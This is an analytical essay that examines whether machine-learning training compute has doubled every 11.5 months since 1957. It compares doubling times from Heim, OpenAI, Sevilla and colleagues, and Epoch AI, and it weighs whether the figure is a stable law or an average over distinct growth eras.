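# Has machine-learning training compute doubled every 11.5 months since 1957, and is that a stable law?

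## Where the 11.5-month figure comes from and what it measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform in a machine-learning system's final training run. Researchers have estimated it for systems from the simple neural networks of the 1950s to today's large language models. The estimates rise so steeply that analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. The slope of that line is often restated as a doubling time, which is how long training compute takes to double.

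The claim that training compute has doubled every 11.5 months since 1957 comes from Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series of online posts he wrote during a summer fellowship at Stanford. The figure could describe a single growth rate that held for 64 years, or an average over periods when compute grew at quite different rates. Heim's own numbers give some reason to suspect it is an average.

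### What Heim reported

Heim set out to update an earlier analysis. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI had published *AI and Compute*, which now stands online as OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. They found that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Heim drew on a public spreadsheet that Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and others maintained, and to which he had added estimates. It held OpenAI's systems together with newer ones such as the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure system AlphaFold, 57 in all. In Section 2.3 of the first part he listed three doubling times:

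- 11.5 months for 1957 to 2021
- 18.0 months for the years before 2012
- 6.2 months for the years after 2012

The 57 systems are spread very unevenly over those years. In his summary of the series, Heim (2021) counted 45 of them between 2012 and mid-2021, which leaves 12 for the preceding 55 years. He also counted 28 released after AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of December 2017, so about half of the dataset comes from its last three and a half years.

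Heim gave more prominence to a doubling time of 6.2 months, which appears in both the abstract of the series and the highlights of its first part. The 11.5-month figure appears once, in a list. Heim mainly wanted to know whether the very fast growth OpenAI had found was continuing. When he restricted his data to OpenAI's period, he got 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Later systems lengthened the doubling time. Only three of them (AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3) had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, which had used the most in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. When a reader asked why his growth rate was so much slower than OpenAI's, Heim answered that it was probably a mixture of different inclusion criteria and a real slowdown that he could not yet explain.

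He declined to interpret the trends for the time being. He would not predict that new systems would stop using more compute, and he warned against assuming that the 2018 rate would return. He wrote that the dataset was incomplete, the selection process was ambiguous, and most of the compute numbers were estimates, because most publications don't disclose them. By his own account, the selection criteria were loose, and a system could qualify with an important publication, many citations, or a performance record on a common benchmark. He was unsure which systems such a trend should be based on. He described the piece as exploratory and said he was more confident in his hardware engineering than in his interpretation of the large trends.

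The choice of systems could matter a lot to the estimate. The 6.2-month figure leaves out a few systems that researchers had designed to need little compute. In the comments, Heim told a reader that there were only one or two of these, and that the doubling time was around seven months with every system included. Leaving out one or two of some 45 entries therefore raised the annual growth factor from about 3.3 to about 3.8. In the post itself, Heim had said of such systems that "ignoring them cannot be the answer".

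### What counts as training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. Heim compares the number of operations to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is roughly 10^20 FLOP.

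The figure counts only the compute used in a system's final training run. In a footnoted copy of the first part, Heim defines this as the last training before the developers stop changing the system's parameters and put it to use. The figure excludes the dozens to hundreds of other runs that developers usually carry out to settle the design. It also excludes inference, the computing that a finished system needs each time somebody uses it. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to the full cost of a project. OpenAI's analysts still chose compute per system over the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best systems are.

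The unit is not fully standardized. Old machines often worked with whole numbers, and many newer chips use short number formats that they can process faster. In the appendix to his series, Heim writes that people now use FLOP for operations of every kind, though this is technically incorrect. He also notes that some analysts count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation and others as two. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, whose database now covers more than 3,200 systems, counts it as two. Its *Estimation* uses whole-number operations in place of FLOP for older systems.

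Most of this does not affect a growth rate. A convention that doubles every count in the dataset raises the whole line without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the convention drifts over time, and a given drift matters more over a shorter window (the span from the first to the last date in the fit). A drift by a factor of two across 64 years would hardly change an 11.5-month doubling time, but the same drift between 2012 and 2021 could change a doubling time of 6.2 months to 5.9 or 6.6.

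### From a fitted line to a doubling time

Heim published his doubling times without describing how he fitted them and without error ranges. The usual method is the log-linear fit, and it is the one that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, describe for their later dataset of 123 systems. One takes the base-10 logarithm of each system's training compute C, plots it against the publication date t in years, and finds the straight line

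log₁₀ C = a + bt

that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. The constant a sets the height of the line. The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. In one year compute grows by a factor of 10^b, and it grows tenfold in 1/b years. It doubles after the time T for which 10^(bT) = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

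T = log₁₀ 2 / b ≈ 0.301 / b years.

A doubling time can be calculated from two well-known systems. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, from May 2020. Compute therefore rose 5.8 orders of magnitude in 7.7 years, or 0.76 a year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so at that rate compute doubled every 0.40 years, or 4.8 months. Heim's fit for roughly the same years, which also includes systems that used less compute, gave 6.2 months.

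Authors in this field use the units interchangeably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at a factor of 5 a year, which equals a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 OOM a year. The table below converts the rates that matter most here.

| Doubling time | Source and period | Growth per year | OOM per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in ten years |
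|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.0 months | Heim, before 2012 | 1.59 times | 0.201 | 60 months | 100 times |
| 11.5 months | Heim, 1957 to 2021 | 2.06 times | 0.314 | 38 months | 1,400 times |
| 6.2 months | Heim, after 2012 | 3.8 times | 0.583 | 21 months | 670,000 times |
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 times | 1.06 | 11 months | 42 billion times |

The last column is included because doubling times make growth rates look closer together than they are. It is arithmetic, not a forecast, and nobody should expect ten years of growth at OpenAI's 2018 rate. Doubling times also obscure how precise an estimate is, because they are inversely proportional to the slope. An error of 0.05 OOM a year in either direction puts the post-2012 doubling time, estimated at 6.2 months, between 5.7 and 6.8 months, while the same error in the pre-2012 slope gives a range of 14 to 24 months.

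A log-linear fit gives a single doubling time whatever the shape of the data. It would do so even if compute had grown slowly for fifty years and then rapidly. Heim's figure of 11.5 months is therefore no evidence that growth was steady at that rate.

The uneven spread of his 57 systems also affects the slope. A least-squares fit gives equal weight to each system, not each year, and a system affects the slope more the further its date is from the dataset's average date. Because 45 of the 57 systems date from 2012 or later, that average cannot fall before 2000. A system from the late 1950s is therefore more than forty years from the average, while one from 2021 is at most about twenty. The few earliest systems have the most influence, and their compute estimates are also the least certain. OpenAI's analysts aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, but only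 within an order of magnitude for older ones.

Heim's two sub-period rates imply less total growth than the single rate for the whole period. Doubling every 18.0 months from 1957 to 2012, then every 6.2 months until the middle of 2021, adds up to about 16.6 OOM. Doubling every 11.5 months over the same years gives about 20.3 OOM, a difference of several thousandfold. The 11.5-month figure is therefore not a time-weighted average of the two sub-period rates. The totals can differ without any mistake because the lines were fitted separately and need not meet. The late systems may start well above the point where the early line ends, which would be a break in level (a break is a date at which the rate or level of a trend changes), or the early systems may cluster at dates that tilt the single line upwards. The three rates alone do not show which explanation is right.

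### Four tests for a stable law

The 11.5-month figure may be a correct summary of the 57 data points. Calling it a stable law adds the claims that the rate stayed about the same throughout and can be expected to continue. Heim did not claim this or propose a way to check it. The four tests below, which organise the rest of the inquiry, are not his.

1. Sub-periods should show similar rates. If one rate held from 1957 to 2021, a cut anywhere in the middle should leave roughly the same slope on both sides, apart from noise. Heim's figures are an awkward start for the law, because his slope after 2012 is 2.9 times his slope before. But the earlier slope rests on 12 systems, and 2012 is a date that analysts picked because they already knew what AlexNet had started.

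2. The rate should depend little on the window and the sample. Moving the first or last year of the fit should not change the answer much, and neither should a reasonable change in the rule for admitting systems. Heim's dataset consists of notable systems, which enter because they were influential, widely cited or state of the art. An analyst might prefer frontier systems, those whose training compute is among the largest of their time. A law about machine learning in general ought to show up in both, even if the two lines stand at different heights.

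3. The rate should predict systems that were not in the fit. Extrapolation, which extends a fitted trend past the dates of its data, gives sharply different answers here. Over the five years from the middle of 2021, a doubling time of 11.5 months implies growth of about 37 times and one of 6.2 months about 820 times. At 18.0 months the growth would be only tenfold. The first two forecasts differ by a factor of 22, which is more than the error that Epoch AI allows for most of its estimates, though less than the factor of 31 that it allows for its most speculative ones. Later training runs should be able to tell them apart.

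4. There should be a reason to expect the rate to persist. A line can fit well for decades and then bend, and nothing in the fit gives warning of it. OpenAI's analysts said as much about their own 3.4-month trend: past growth was not enough to tell how long it would last. They expected cost eventually to limit how many chips a developer could run in parallel, and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip. A defender of the 11.5-month law needs something that pushes the other way, some mechanism that would bring growth back towards a doubling every 11.5 months whenever it ran faster or slower.

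Some tests matter more than others. A clear failure on sub-periods is enough to reject a constant rate, however well a single line fits the whole period. A rate that passed the first three tests but failed the fourth would be a real regularity in the record, but we wouldn't know how long it would last. Anyone who used it for planning would be assuming that the conditions behind it had not changed.

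## The case for a single growth rate since 1957

No author, including Heim, appears to have argued that a doubling every 11.5 months is a law. Anyone making that case has to build it from remarks written for other purposes.

Sevilla and colleagues wrote in their introduction that compute has been "astonishingly regular over time", in contrast to the many other factors that make progress in machine learning hard to predict. They then divide the history into three eras with different growth rates, so "regular" presumably means that the systems of each era lie fairly close to a line. In their own summary of the paper, they list the three eras among its "more speculative contributions", because earlier work had found only two. They express doubts about the boundary around 2015 but not about the speed-up that began between 2010 and 2012.

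Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, come closer to a general claim. They report exponential growth "at roughly constant rates over long periods", but mostly for the output of AI research. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents double about every ten years. To explain this they use a standard economic formula,

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8,

where Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of researchers and A a productivity term. Each doubling of K raises output by only 15 per cent, so it takes five doublings of computing power to double output. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes ten years. K covers all computers that American businesses own, and the formula needs AI's share of them to stay constant. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt that it did. They point out that the revenue of the chip designer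 NVIDIA rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. For the training compute of individual systems, they accept that growth was faster in later periods. The best recent argument for constant long-run rates therefore makes an exception of the very quantity at issue here.

### Growth through changes of hardware, method and funding

Still, training compute kept growing through changes in funding and hardware that might well have stopped it. OpenAI's analysts extended their data back to the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959, and concluded that booms and "AI winters", the periods when disappointment cut research funding, had only a small effect on the compute used in training. Growth also continued as researchers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for machine learning.

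According to OpenAI, dividing the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016, so larger runs were of limited value. Researchers then overcame this limit by finding ways to use many more chips at once, including much larger batches of data and automated searches for better network designs.

The total growth is also large enough to make a long-run average fairly robust. Sevilla and colleagues' fitted lines run from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to about 6 × 10^22 in 2022. That is 18.3 orders of magnitude in 70 years, or a doubling every 13.8 months. An error of one order of magnitude at either end would change this doubling time by less than a month. It is therefore roughly true that training compute has doubled about once a year, on average, since the 1950s.

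The evidence about AI winters is weaker than it looks, because the old data can probably rule out a long halt in compute growth but not a short one. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI's extension rested on order-of-magnitude estimates for ten papers from before 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk list two winters, 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. If compute otherwise doubled every two years, a complete stop during the first would have left it eight times lower, and an error in a single estimate could hide that. A complete stop during the second would have left it about 90 times lower, which would probably show.

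Training compute can grow in every decade without growing at a constant rate. OpenAI's analysts saw "two distinct eras" in the same data, the first with a doubling time of about two years.

### What a long window averages out

Growth rates fitted to short periods can be badly misleading. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, put it at more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Lyzhov had noticed that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. A defender of the single rate can argue that both analysts mistook a temporary burst or pause for the trend, and that fitting a longer period avoids this mistake.

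There is good statistics behind this. If the systems in a log-linear fit scatter around the line by a typical amount s, the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is the date of each system and t̄ the average date. For n systems spread evenly over a window of W years, this is about 3.5s / (W√n). With the same number of systems per year, doubling the length of the window cuts the uncertainty by a factor of 2.8.

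Epoch AI's 2024 update of its growth estimates shows how much less certain an estimate from a shorter period can be. It found that the training compute of notable systems grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and 4.4 times a year since February 2022, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. These intervals correspond to doubling times of 5.5 to 6.4 months for the longer period and 3.4 to 20.5 months for the shorter one. The shorter fit alone therefore could not exclude a doubling time of 11.5 months.

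But the same comparison counts against 11.5 months. Fourteen years is long enough to smooth out OpenAI's burst and Lyzhov's pause, and the doubling time over that period is 5.9 months. The standard error formula also assumes a single true slope. If the slope changed partway, a longer window gives a more precise estimate of a mixture of the earlier and later slopes.

The defender could reply that the whole period since 2010 was a burst, which is possible. But averaging works when the fluctuations are numerous and short compared with the window. If the period since 2010 was a burst, the record since 1957 contains one slow stretch of more than fifty years and one fast stretch of a decade or so. Two stretches are too few to show how long slow and fast stretches typically last, or whether they alternate at all.

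A related defence is based on simplicity. Douglas and Verstyuk favour a model with few adjustable numbers because several decades of annual observations, each closely related to the one before, make a small sample. Heim had only 12 systems from before 2012, so his data may be too sparse to support a second slope. This is a fair objection to dividing the history into many short periods, but a much weaker one to a single break around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 17 to 29 months before 2010, from 19 systems, and 5.0 to 6.2 months afterwards, from 98 systems. A doubling time of 11.5 months falls between these ranges.

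### The average as a starting estimate

A forecaster in 2021 who did not know whether future growth would resemble the years before 2012 or the years after might have used the long-run average. It looks like a cautious choice because it assumes neither. This is perhaps the most reasonable use of the 11.5-month figure, because it does not require the rate to have been constant.

Using a single growth rate requires the forecaster to choose an average. If every year since 1957 is an equally good guide to the next one, Heim's two sub-period rates combine to give a doubling time of about 14 months. The 11.5-month figure comes from a fit that weights systems rather than years, and not knowing the future is no reason to prefer that weighting.

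A forecaster who uses the 11.5-month figure is in effect giving 70 per cent odds to a return of growth as slow as before 2012. Measured in orders of magnitude a year, the 11.5-month rate equals an average of Heim's slow rate from before 2012 and his fast rate from after it, with 70 per cent of the weight on the slow rate. Few people who watched the field in 2021 would have offered those odds, though how much weight the most recent rate deserves is a question for the statistical work on forecasting technology trends.

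Even a forecaster who accepts the 70-to-30 odds should be careful with the average. The expected growth over five years is a factor of about 250, but the 11.5-month rate gives a factor of only 37, which is also far from the growth at either rate the forecaster thinks possible. Someone deciding how large a data centre to build would do better to consider the two scenarios separately.

The argument is stronger for longer forecasts. Over thirty years, the current period might end and others might follow, so knowing the present rate is less useful to a forecaster. An average over many past periods would then be a natural starting point, but the record of training compute has only two or three.

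### Moore's law and Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Moore's law is the obvious precedent for a long-lasting exponential trend in computing. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, and that rate roughly held for decades. People often use the name more loosely. For example, CSET's *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University report with the same title as OpenAI's analysis, applies it to the computing power of a single microchip.

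Moore's law held partly because the semiconductor industry planned around it. From the 1990s, companies published joint roadmaps that set out years ahead what each new generation of chips would require. A chipmaker that fell behind schedule could expect to lose customers to rivals that had kept up, while one that tried to move far ahead would find that its suppliers did not yet have the equipment ready. Both pressures pushed the rate of progress back towards its usual value.

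Training compute has no known equivalent. Heim published the 11.5-month figure in 2021, so no laboratory can have planned around it in the preceding 64 years. AI companies also have no joint roadmap for the size of their training runs. OpenAI's analysts cited the "precedent for exponential trends in computing" when they argued that nobody should be confident that the trend they had measured would soon stop. That is a sensible use of the precedent, but it supports continued growth in general, and would support a doubling time of 3.4 or 18 months as well as one of 11.5.

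Moore's law also accounts for only part of the growth. A doubling every two years is 0.15 OOM a year, about half of what an 11.5-month doubling time requires. Over 64 years the other half is about ten orders of magnitude, which must have come from things such as larger budgets, more chips and longer training. Moore's law doesn't explain why those should grow steadily. The pace of Moore's law itself may not have lasted, despite the industry's planning. Douglas and Verstyuk note that many authors think it has slowed, and they find this consistent with their data on the price of computing.

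A defender might also cite Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, because he did claim to have found a law. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argued that computing had moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and that each technology took over as the previous one ran out of room for improvement. This fits the point that growth continued through changes of hardware.

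Kurzweil's law does not support a constant doubling time, however, because in it the growth rate itself rises. By his reckoning, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around the middle, and every year by the end. On a logarithmic plot such a history curves upwards. In the simplest version one would write

log₁₀ C = a + bt + ct²

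with c greater than zero, whereas a constant doubling time needs c to be exactly zero. If training compute followed Kurzweil's pattern, 11.5 months would be too short a doubling time for the early years and too long for the late ones. Heim's two sub-period figures do differ in that direction, although two rates cannot distinguish a gradual curve from a single sudden change.

### Laws, trends and other things being equal

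The philosopher Karl Popper examined this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He criticized historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that can be used to predict the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished laws from trends by their logical form. A law applies to every case of a certain kind, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper gave "trends such as technical progress" as an example of what people mistake for laws.

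One of Popper's examples, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is a thread that breaks. Explaining the break requires both a law, for instance that every thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound, and an initial condition, here that somebody hung two pounds on it. Popper thought that a trend could be explained in the same way, and that it would then last as long as its conditions did. The historicist's error is to leave out the conditions. To avoid this error, Popper advised trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear. Such circumstances are easy to imagine for training compute, because Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending, and companies can stop increasing what they spend.

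Popper also objected that history happens only once. A law must be tested on new cases, and a process that never repeats doesn't provide any. The sociologist Dunning replied, in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, that whether something counts as unique depends partly on how generally one describes it. No two societies are identical, but one can still compare how several of them became industrial states. An analyst could similarly treat image recognition, language and games as separate cases of compute growth. These cases would not be very independent, because the people who build these systems buy similar chips and often work for the same companies.

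Dunning mostly agrees with Popper about trends. He writes that one may extrapolate a trend if there are grounds for believing that the conditions that maintain it will last. He complains that Popper ignored the possibility that one trend may maintain another, though Popper does allow for it in a parenthesis. This possibility matters for training compute because two of the conditions behind its growth, falling prices for computation and rising budgets, are trends that need their own explanations.

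A defender might fairly object that Popper's standard for a law is too strict. Economists say that a higher price reduces demand, other things being equal, and they don't abandon the principle when incomes rise and people buy more anyway. But "other things being equal" can become an excuse for any failure. To prevent this, the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that whenever the regularity fails, an interfering factor must explain the failure and also explain something else. This test rules out factors that serve only to rescue the law, but it allows rising incomes, which also explain why people take more holidays.

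The 11.5-month rate does badly even by this gentler standard. A defender can attribute the faster growth after 2012 to interfering factors, such as the arrival of graphics chips and corporate money, which also explain NVIDIA's sales. But for the 55 years before that, growth was slower than the 11.5-month rate. The defender would have to explain what held growth back for so long, and why we should expect a rate of 11.5 months when nothing interferes, given that it was not the rate in either period.

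With a fixed budget and a fixed training time, training compute grows as fast as the price of computation falls. That statement would meet the standard more easily than Heim's figure, because we can explain why it should be true, and a sudden rise in budgets would be a legitimate exception. But chip prices would set the growth rate, and there is no reason to expect a doubling every 11.5 months. So in Popper's terms, Heim's figure is a singular statement about the past.

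## The case for separate periods with different growth rates

The main alternative to a single growth rate is that training compute has grown at different rates in different periods. The analysts who assembled the main datasets all hold some version of this view. They agree that growth sped up sharply between about 2010 and 2012, but they are much less sure whether the growth rate has changed again since.

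### OpenAI's two periods

Amodei and Hernandez estimated their 3.4-month doubling time from only 15 systems. They chose relatively well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and for which there was enough information to estimate that compute. By OpenAI's figures, training compute rose about 300,000-fold between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it about sixfold.

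Two of their worked examples show how researchers managed this. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games. About four years later, researchers at Google ran 800 GPUs for 28 days to search automatically for better network designs. The search used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet, each 2.7 times as fast, and ran about five times as long. Most of the roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute therefore came from using more chips.

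Amodei and Hernandez also divided the years up to 2017 into four stages according to the equipment researchers used. Before 2012, few people trained on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016, large projects used ten to a hundred faster ones. The last stage began in 2016 with methods that let many more chips work at once. But these stages do not have separate growth rates, because OpenAI's 3.4-month trend covers all the years from 2012 on.

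OpenAI's two-year doubling time for the years before 2012 comes from the ten older papers that Girish Sastry and three co-authors added in 2019. At that rate, compute grew by eight orders of magnitude from 1959 to 2012. It grew by another five and a half in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Sastry and his co-authors thought the trend probably reflected both how much compute people could use and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments, but they were reluctant to draw a strong conclusion from so little data.

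### Three eras in a larger dataset

Sevilla and colleagues had 123 systems, about five times as many as OpenAI's two analyses together. To find out how uncertain their doubling times were, they redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and repeated the fit. Each time they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, because they expected most estimates to be accurate within about a factor of two. They reported these results for the three eras:

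| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, of all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months |

"Large-scale" systems used much more training compute than others of about the same date, and "regular-scale" systems are the rest. The paper's fit gave an early doubling time of 21.3 months, but this appears as 20 months in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion.

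Heim's doubling time of 11.5 months lies outside the first two intervals and inside the third. The third interval does not confirm it, because that fit covers 16 exceptionally large systems over little more than six years, while Heim's covers notable systems of all sizes over 64 years. Any agreement between the two doubling times would be a coincidence.

The single rate's failure in the early period is more surprising than its failure later, because the early data are so poor. But with 19 systems spread over 58 years, an extra random error of an order of magnitude in each estimate would typically change the fitted doubling time by only about two months. Errors could hide a true doubling time of 11.5 months only if they drifted in one direction by more than eight orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2010.

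The interval for the second period is probably too wide. Elsewhere in the paper, a fit to 77 regular-scale systems from 2010 to 2022 has an interval of only 5.1 to 6.2 months. The row for the second period may come from a fit that stopped in 2016, since its fitted line ends at 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which regular-scale systems reached around that year. A doubling time of 11.5 months is too long for this period under either interval.

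Sevilla and colleagues also looked at fields separately and found that the fast growth after 2009 extended beyond image recognition, AlexNet's field. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision and every 4.8 months in language, with intervals reaching up to 7.4 and 6.2 months. In a group of smaller fields, including speech and robotics, it doubled every 6.8 months. Only game-playing systems showed no clear trend, with an interval wide enough to include both falling compute and a doubling time of nearly three years.

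The third era is much less well established than the other two. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that it began in late 2015, when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo used far more compute than the existing trend predicted. They attribute the jump to large companies that were willing to pay much more for a few flagship projects. They cite costs of about $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These are rough outside estimates, but they are consistent with spending on such projects having jumped suddenly and then stopped rising so fast.

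The third era's two growth rates, however, could not both have lasted. In the fits for 2016 to 2022, large-scale systems start with about 1,300 times as much compute as regular-scale ones and end with about 30 times as much. If both rates had continued, the two lines would have crossed around 2027, after which regular-scale systems would have used more compute than large-scale ones.

The slower growth among the largest systems also depends heavily on two programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues separately analysed systems that set a new record for training compute. These records doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Excluding the two programs lowered the later figure to 7.5 months, which removed almost all of the slowdown. Each fit used only seven to nine systems, too few to settle whether growth slowed. Sevilla and colleagues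 wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models".

### Why the change dates from about 2010

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Histories often date its rise from September 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because they think nearly everything notable about AlexNet already existed by then.

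GPUs are their clearest example. Researchers had pointed out by 2005 that these chips were useful for large machine-learning systems, and others used them to train image-recognition networks in 2006. In 2009 a group used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters. By 2010 some networks had as many as nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and some of these had beaten the best earlier results at reading handwritten digits.

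Speech recognition researchers turned to deep networks during the same years. Participants at a 2009 workshop proposed that further progress would require deep networks, and by early 2012 researchers at four leading laboratories agreed that these networks would bring major advances. AlexNet's victory may therefore have spread an approach that specialists had already adopted.

Moving the boundary between the periods from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling times very little. The early one falls from 21.3 to 19.6 months, and the later one rises from 5.6 to 5.7. This strengthens the case for separate periods, because readers can accept the change in growth rate without accepting a contested history of deep learning.

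The choice of year has more effect on how closely the two lines meet. With a boundary at 2010, the early line ends at about 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the later one starts at 10^15, five times higher. With a boundary at 2012, the later line starts more than 30 times higher than the early one ends. Some systems from 2010 and 2011 already belonged to the faster trend, and a line fitted to them and all earlier systems rises too slowly to reach them. A change of slope around 2010 therefore describes the data more simply than a change of slope and a jump in 2012.

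This also helps explain why Heim's rates for the periods before and after 2012 imply 3.7 orders of magnitude less growth than his single line. If his two lines were also about 30-fold apart at 2012, the jump between them would account for 1.5 of those orders of magnitude. The rest may be because a few early systems made the single line steeper.

### The frontier since 2018

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI looked again at whether growth among the largest systems had slowed. It replaced the earlier definition of a large-scale system with a new one, counting a system as frontier if its training compute was among the ten highest at the time of its release. By this definition, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every 5.0 months. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth slowed during this period. Its preferred summary is that compute grew by a factor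 of 4.2 a year after about 2018 (90 per cent interval 3.6 to 4.9), doubling every 5.8 months. The slowdown could have come as early as October 2016 or as late as August 2019.

Epoch AI considered its estimates together and recommended describing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year, which is a doubling time of 5.2 to 6.0 months. That is about twice as fast as Heim's long-run rate. So even if the slowdown of 2018 was real, it was much smaller than the speed-up around 2010.

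Epoch AI offered an explanation that it called a "compute overhang" but said it was not confident in. Until about 2018, most experiments were small compared with the available computing power. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could scale up quickly by assembling modest but rapidly expanding groups of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to arrange.

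The records in Epoch AI's list of notable systems, which runs to September 2025, give the account some support. Google's translation system GNMT reached 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016. Three years later the record was only 3.3 times higher, at 2.2 × 10^22. It then rose 14-fold in eight months, with GPT-3. This pattern fits a temporary obstacle near 10^22 FLOP at least as well as a lasting change to a slower rate. The GNMT figure is uncertain, however, because the published details left a wide range for how much data the final system had used, and OpenAI's analysts took a value in the middle.

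Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of its preferred fit in 2024, saying that most of their compute went into simulating games and that they distorted the trend. Including them lowered the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year in the same kind of fit. But the later list puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero never held the record, and the post-2018 stall that Lyzhov reported was largely an estimation error.

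The lower figure would also reduce the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in OpenAI's comparison from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold, a doubling every 5.8 months. Some evidence of faster growth before 2018 would remain, since the increase from AlexNet to GNMT still implies a doubling every 3.5 months.

Growth in training compute also slowed for language models. In the 2024 analysis, compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, doubling every 3.7 months. Among the ten largest language models at each date, growth fell to a factor of about 5 a year around the middle of 2020. According to Epoch AI, language models had started far below the largest systems in other fields and were catching up, but once they became the largest systems, in about 2020, they could grow only as fast as the frontier did.

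The newest figures show no further slowdown. On Epoch AI's 2026 dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The 90 per cent interval for this rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months. The largest language models are now also the largest systems of any kind, so this rate describes the whole frontier reasonably well.

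Growth may have paused recently in a way the average does not show. The same summary lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large AI companies have been investing heavily in more efficient algorithms and using a great deal of compute for experiments, which do not count as training compute. But companies may have trained larger systems without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. Sevilla and colleagues had already listed unpublished systems as one possible cause of the slowdown they saw in 2022.

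### Were the periods drawn to fit the data?

A sceptic could object that people chose the periods after seeing the graph. Cutting a scattered set of points at a convenient place will give somewhat different slopes on the two sides. The number of proposed changes has also grown with the data. OpenAI dated one change to 2012, Sevilla and colleagues added another in 2015, and Epoch AI then found one in 2018 for frontier systems and one in 2020 for language models. With enough such changes, separate growth periods could fit any history.

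The objection applies especially to the third era. Sevilla and colleagues say they first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to reproduce that selection. They add in their summary of the paper that other thresholds give much the same trend. The result therefore does not depend on one exact cut-off, but using any such threshold still means assuming that there are two kinds of system to separate.

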